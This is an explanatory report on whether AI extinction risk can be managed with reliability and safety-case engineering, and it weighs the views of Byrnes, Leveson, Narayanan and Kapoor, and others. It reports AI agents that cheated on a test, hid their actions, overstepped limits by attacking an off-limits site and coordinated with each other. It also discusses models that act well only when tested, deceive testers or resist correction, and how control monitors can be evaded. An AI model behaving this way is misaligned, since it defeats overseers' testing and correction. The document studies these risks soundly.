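The incidents provide some evidence for two of the argument's four premises, that AI can have aims that differ from ours and that it can act against us to pursue them. Until 2026, people could dismiss both as speculation about future machines. But the AI's aim in these incidents was to cheat on a test, and a tendency to cheat may or may not develop into something more dangerous.

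The other two premises are that AI will far exceed people and that people will fail to stop it. These agents were weaker than a skilled team of people in some ways and faster in others, so they don't show how capable AI will become. People stopped them with ordinary measures, such as cancelling passwords and switching off machines, but that doesn't prove the same measures would work against a much more capable system. RAND thought an AI would need four things to kill everyone, and the agents showed only part of one, the ability to hide what they were doing. They controlled no physical systems, had no human accomplices, and couldn't keep running without people.

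We also can't tell from the incidents how often agents behave like this. We know only about the cases that somebody noticed, and nobody has published a count of comparable tasks in which agents stayed within their limits. Even in ExploitGym, where OpenAI had chosen conditions that made trouble more likely, about 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands used the message board.

The most important question for the extinction argument is whether the same agents would have done something much worse if that had helped them pass. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it. They also couldn't run the research model themselves. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model after the attack and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

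## Can AI danger be treated as a reliability problem?

Some commentators concluded from the incidents of 2026 that AI companies should operate like airlines and oil refineries. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes the incidents mostly to flaws in oversight and engineering, and argues that known security practices can fix them. These practices are part of a larger method that depends on several conditions AI may not meet.

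### What safety engineers do

A hospital pump that drips a painkiller into a patient's vein is a simple example. Its engineers start with a specification, which says what the pump must do and in what conditions. The pump might have to keep the flow within 5% of the rate the nurse sets, on mains power or on battery. The engineers then list the hazards, the states that could hurt someone, such as too fast a flow or air in the tube. They use the parts' past failure rates to estimate how often each hazard will arise.

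Suppose the flow sensor sticks once in 10,000 hours, and the software that should detect this misses it one time in 100. The pump then gives an overdose about once in a million hours. If that is too often, the engineers can add a barrier, such as a mechanical valve that closes when the flow is too fast. The valve should be independent of the software so one fault can't disable both. Once hospitals are using the pump, the maker monitors it and investigates near misses as well as accidents to find out which estimates were wrong.

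Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, used to work at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he explains that such engineers have a detailed model of how a device works and compare the model's predictions with test measurements. They don't trust a device just because it passed its tests. If a part survives a vibration test but shakes twice as much as the model predicted, they still have a problem, because something is happening that they don't understand.

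Companies must also decide how much risk to accept. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor gives typical limits. (MIRI is Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, but the engineer's views are personal.) A well-run American oil company accepts, from any single source, roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person, which is about an average American's chance of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a space mission. Where an accident could kill thousands, companies want many more layers of protection, and a mature industry doesn't start an operation it can't show to be safe enough.

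A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that the operators of British platforms write safety cases and submit them to a regulator. Under this system, the operator has to show that the platform is safe, whereas before an inspector had to find something wrong with it.

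### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues that a system can be reliable without being safe. In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, she describes a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. Its programmers had set it to sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if anything went wrong in the plant. The computer had just added a catalyst and begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate, as programmed, so the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

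The opposite also happens. A lift that stops between floors whenever a sensor fails is unreliable, but it doesn't drop anyone.

Leveson's method therefore starts with the accident that people want to prevent and asks who or what is in a position to prevent it. For each action that person or machine can take, the analyst considers four ways it could go wrong:

- Nobody takes the action when it is needed.
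- Someone takes it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

For OpenAI's hacking test, one such action was stopping it. In June, staff traced an alarm to the test and let it continue, which is a failure of the first kind. An analysis of how often the agents gave wrong answers would not have included that decision. The engineering claim is therefore much stronger when it covers the whole organisation than when it covers only the model's reliability.

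### The case for using it on AI

Pinker admits that he didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家, and his case for safety engineering partly reflects that surprise. If recklessness is the problem, safety engineering is a suitable remedy, because inspectors and courts have plenty of experience restraining reckless companies. Breakthrough Journal's writers, who have spent long careers studying fears about nuclear power and climate change, reach a similar view. They find that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the measures needed are less sweeping than either people who are alarmed or their critics suppose.

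Narayanan and Kapoor give a more detailed argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases doctors had already found. This was an ordinary engineering mistake, and an outside check on real patients exposed it.

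They think such mistakes already slow the spread of AI wherever errors have serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't let them learn by crashing. Governments can add rules when new dangers appear. After the 2010 share-price crash, for example, American regulators tightened the limits that halt trading.

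This is good evidence about hospitals and roads, but it is less helpful for AI companies' own laboratories, where a model can do damage without any customer having to trust it first. The July attack, for example, came mostly from agents running on a model that OpenAI had never released.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control a system without first giving it the right aims, by restricting what it can access, recording what it does and building in ways to stop it. Similarly, a bank that limits how much each cashier can withdraw doesn't need to know the cashiers' motives.

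Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who helped OpenAI analyse the hazards of an early code-writing model, argued in 2023 that AI developers had confused safety with alignment. She also doubted that anyone could assess the risk of a general-purpose model without specifying its use. She proposed borrowing from driverless cars, whose makers state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A hospital could similarly approve a model only to summarise letters for doctors who will check them, and estimate its errors in that job alone. This would make risk much easier to assess, but it would also rule out the product AI companies most want to sell, an agent that can do almost anything.

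Joshua Achiam of OpenAI counts himself among the people worried that AI could cause extinction. In 2021 he wrote that this group's wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" such clever people had ever made. Byrnes wrote his essay partly as a reply.

### How much testing would it take?

Suppose a company wants to show that its agent causes a serious accident in fewer than one task in a million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without an accident would be (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the company needs that chance to fall to 5%. This takes about three million tasks, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If one accident happens along the way, the company needs about 4.7 million tasks in total.

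An AI company could manage this, since 1,000 copies of the agent would finish in about four months if each task took an hour. Aviation's standard for its most critical systems is much stricter, at around one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in 1993 that nobody can test software for long enough to demonstrate such a low failure rate, since it would take about 340,000 years on one machine. Aircraft makers therefore rely heavily on understanding the design, which AI companies mostly can't do.

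The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use. Three million versions of nearly the same task may reveal little more than a few hundred would. Suppose also that 1% of real tasks are of a kind nobody thought to test, and that the agent causes an accident in one in 1,000 of those. These tasks alone would produce one accident per 100,000 tasks, ten times the rate the company thinks it has ruled out.

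Barriers can make up for an agent that isn't reliable enough, provided they don't fail together. The table compares two cases in which each barrier fails 1% of the time. In the first, the barriers fail independently. In the second, a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all of them.

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
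|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, the shared cause occurs once in 1,000 tasks, so adding barriers cannot bring the failure rate below that. The third barrier is almost useless, and the company would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook in AI. If a human reviewer and an AI monitor both read the agent's own summary of its work, one false summary defeats both, even though they look like two barriers. Kim and colleagues' comparison of models suggests that two AI monitors may also make the same mistakes.

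An engineer of large computer systems, commenting on Byrnes's essay, found that each improvement in reliability beyond about 99.9% costs far more than the last, partly because it rules out new features and quick changes. AI companies compete with each other on new features and on how quickly they can make changes.

### Can anyone write the specification?

Byrnes thinks the method fails at its first step, specifying what the system must do. A bridge designer knows what a bridge has to do, down to how far it may sway in a given wind. But suppose a company wants an AI to do what Jeff Bezos did and build a huge business by itself. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed yet. An AI that could do the same would be valuable because it would do things nobody had thought to specify.

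One reply is that engineers only need to specify what the AI must not do. Leveson's method works this way, and someone raised it in the discussion of the essay. For example, engineers can keep a machine from being struck by lightning by making sure it is never outdoors in a storm, without having to describe everything it does.

Byrnes answers that a clever system that follows any list of prohibitions to the letter will find loopholes in it. If the system follows the spirit instead, the list can be a single line telling it not to do bad things, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it will obey even that. The July attack gives him some support. Some agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway, so a longer list would probably not have stopped them.

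Still, a specification doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. Another commenter points out that AI companies already write long descriptions of how their chatbots should respond to questions about weapons or illness, and extend them as the models improve. Engineers can also enforce some prohibitions without relying on the model to interpret or follow them correctly. For example, they can keep a model off the internet by running it on a machine with no connection.

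### Behaviour that changes after the test

Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car may work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and still skid at the first bend on a cold, wet road. He is willing to believe that developers can make language models reliable at a particular job in familiar conditions. But after years of work, nobody has made one that users can't trick into breaking its rules. The more the conditions of use differ from those of testing, the more engineers need a theory of how the system works, because their measurements no longer apply directly.

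An AI system may also notice when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise. If it can recognise all the company's tests, even three million trials without a failure can't reduce that 1%, because such a model would have passed them too.

The MIRI engineer explains this with a distinction from oil refining. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver soon notices it, while a flat spare is a hidden failure because the driver discovers it only when the spare is needed. Evident failures are less dangerous because people can find and repair them. If an AI deceives its testers and they catch it, the failure is evident. But if the company then trains the model until it passes that test, it may have taught the model either to be honest or to avoid being caught, in which case the failure is now hidden.

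Companies can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training, making tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work, and continuing to monitor models in use. They can also study a model's internal workings, which may reveal intentions that its written output conceals. These are all recognisable engineering measures, but a company that finds nothing wrong can't yet tell how much its methods would have missed.

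### Barriers against an opponent

The failure rates in the table assume that faults are not deliberate. An adversary looks for weak points, and a barrier that stops 99.9% of accidents may not stop an adversary that has found one. Even if attempts are random and barriers let through only one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI safety to computer security. A program may work correctly for millions of users, yet an attacker can search for the one strange input that makes it fail. They think a superintelligence would search for similar weaknesses in every safeguard around it.

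Security engineers have ways to deal with opponents. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research tested some of them on AI. They assumed that a strong model, GPT-4, was trying to slip harmful code past its supervisors. A weaker model that they trusted rated how suspicious each piece of code looked, and people inspected a limited number of the most suspicious ones. The researchers then played the opponent and looked for the best attack on each set of safeguards. A company can use this method to estimate how strong its safeguards are without assuming that the AI means well, but it works only as long as people can think of attacks about as good as the AI's.

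A commenter on Byrnes's essay is more hopeful, arguing that if 99.9% of AI systems were trustworthy, people could use them to catch the other 0.1%, much as honest institutions cope with a few dishonest employees. That would work if the untrustworthy systems were scattered exceptions. In the July attack, however, a bad idea spread through the copies' messages to one another, and hundreds of them joined in.

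### No second try

Engineering usually improves through failure. Aircraft are safe largely because investigators have learned from thousands of crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can't work for a superintelligence, because if the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. They compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs after launch.

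Engineers can update a space probe's software only while they can still communicate with it. In 1982, NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update to its battery-charging software. The update accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and NASA never heard from the lander again. An AI that resisted correction would pose a similar problem, because people would need its cooperation to fix the fault that made it resist.

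Their comparison with nuclear reactors is about speed. A reactor is controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons from splitting uranium are delayed, by up to about a minute. As long as the chain reaction depends on those late neutrons, its power rises slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. If the reaction can grow even slightly without them, its power can multiply many times within a second. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, though nobody knows whether the margin before it is as narrow.

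But people have succeeded on the first try. Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The component worked even though they couldn't test it there beforehand. They could run radiation and heat tests on it, and they understood the physics that connected those tests to the sun. Engineers have also had second tries with reactors, since they survived to study the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

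Kraus's hope that step-by-step testing will keep working depends on AI improving gradually, so that developers can learn from each model how to handle the next. Byrnes replies that gradual improvement doesn't help if the danger appears only at full scale. If physicists had feared that a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, they wouldn't have learned much by exploding one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, and so on.

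The comparison is a little too strong, because smaller bombs would have given no warning, while weaker AI models have already cheated, hidden evidence and broken into computers. Companies can learn from these incidents, but they can't safely rehearse a situation in which an AI really could take over. The argument therefore doesn't apply to most AI accidents, which leave plenty of people to investigate them. It isn't an argument against engineering either. Byrnes thinks standard engineering practices are the bare minimum for getting something right the first time, and that the AI companies lack the time, the culture and mostly even the desire to follow them.

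### What would a safety case for AI say?

In 2024, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two co-authors described four arguments that a developer could use in a safety case. The developer could argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For very powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust.

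The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. The argument from control depends on barriers that still work when an opponent tries to get past them. The argument from trustworthiness requires knowing what a model will do when nobody is testing it. AI companies will therefore have to rely on these harder arguments as the possible harm grows.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases that cover training. Most safety checks had focused on the release of a finished model, but the July attack showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release. A safety case for training has to address abilities the model doesn't have yet, so the developer must either predict them or commit to stopping when certain signs appear.

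A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. It had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the key dangers. Leveson has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One remedy is an outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval, which is close to the independent oversight Pinker wants.

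The MIRI engineer would also ask each company for its residual risk, the risk that remains after all its precautions, and knows of no leading company that has published such an estimate for its AI work. For comparison, the engineer cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he would have left the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. The engineer starts from a survey's median of 5% to 10% for extinction, and guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100 and that a huge research effort would cut it by another factor of 10. In the best case, starting from 5%, the remaining risk would be 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit.

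If the survey is roughly right, the comparison shows how far AI is from the standards of other industries. But as the engineer acknowledges, the survey figure is an opinion about an entire field, whereas a refinery's figures describe known equipment over one year. Without a calculation like the one Compton's physicists made, an engineer's format makes these guesses look more exact than they are.

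### Which policies do both sides support?

People who disagree about superintelligence can agree on many measures. The Korea Times asks the US Congress to require companies to report dangerous abilities and safety incidents confidentially, to clarify who pays when AI harms third parties, and to fund testing and research into how models work. It also calls for outside audits and better defences for power grids and other essential systems. All of these would help against an ordinary malfunction, and most would also help against a hostile AI. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies made a voluntary agreement at the White House to adopt internal controls, outside audits and more board oversight.

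Auditors need to be careful too. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up to help guard against such threats, accidentally launched a cyberattack while testing a model.

The two sides disagree about whether to slow AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, as when many firms depend on one supplier.

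The MIRI engineer, like Yudkowsky and Soares, favours an international agreement, and considers it the most cost-effective way to reduce the risk. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If the danger is real, resilience can't replace such measures, because people have to survive a disaster to recover from it. But a ban on superintelligence wouldn't prevent the harm done by less advanced systems, such as a faulty sepsis tool.

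Whether a ban would save lives overall depends heavily on the odds of extinction. Suppose it removes nine-tenths of that risk but delays by ten years medical advances that would have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 62 million deaths a year. The delay leads to about 6.2 million deaths. The ban saves 72 million lives on average if the risk of extinction was 1%, but only 72,000 if it was one in 100,000. It saves more lives than the delay loses if the risk is above about one in 1,200. This calculation leaves out future generations, the chance that the ban fails and the harm governments might do in enforcing it. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such risk figures and make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

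Even people who fear extinction disagree about tactics. IT之家 reports that Alexander wants better safety research and international agreements to slow AI. But he opposes urging worried companies and employees to stop on their own, because this could leave people worse prepared if the race continues without them. Zvi disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks people building something that might kill everyone should simply stop.

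Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says companies can slow down whenever they like and are really asking the government to protect them from competitors. Amodei replies that the companies would at least need an exemption from competition law, since an agreement among rivals to slow down could count as illegal collusion.

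One proposal falls between resilience and a ban. In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they didn't ask for a slowdown now. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could support this, just as a factory owner installs an emergency stop button without expecting to press it. Some people will fear, though, that governments would use such powers too readily.

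### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause. Some researchers who study the harms AI already causes objected that it gave too much attention to speculative ones. Critics made similar objections in 2026. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made the real problems worse. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* claims that discussing what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now.

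Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. All the groups remained much more concerned about the immediate harms.

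American polling in 2026 fits this result. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that 80% of voters thought widespread job losses from AI were likely and 64% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, so at least 44% believed both. The experiments are better evidence, though, because a poll can't show whether one worry affects the other.

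The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading headlines. They didn't measure how legislators spend their time, which research gets funded or what journalists leave out. Time, funding and news coverage are limited in a way that worry isn't. If a committee devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence, it can't hold one on biased hiring software that month. But alarm can also lead to more hearings. The Contrarian itself grants that the latest wave of alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation and has brought new action in states and cities.

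The Contrarian's complaint about responsibility is separate, and the experiments don't address it. If a company describes an attack as the work of a mysterious new intelligence, people may forget to ask who left the test running. Accident investigators have a good habit of tracing each failure back to the decisions that allowed it, including those made by managers. They can do this whether or not the machine had a goal of its own.
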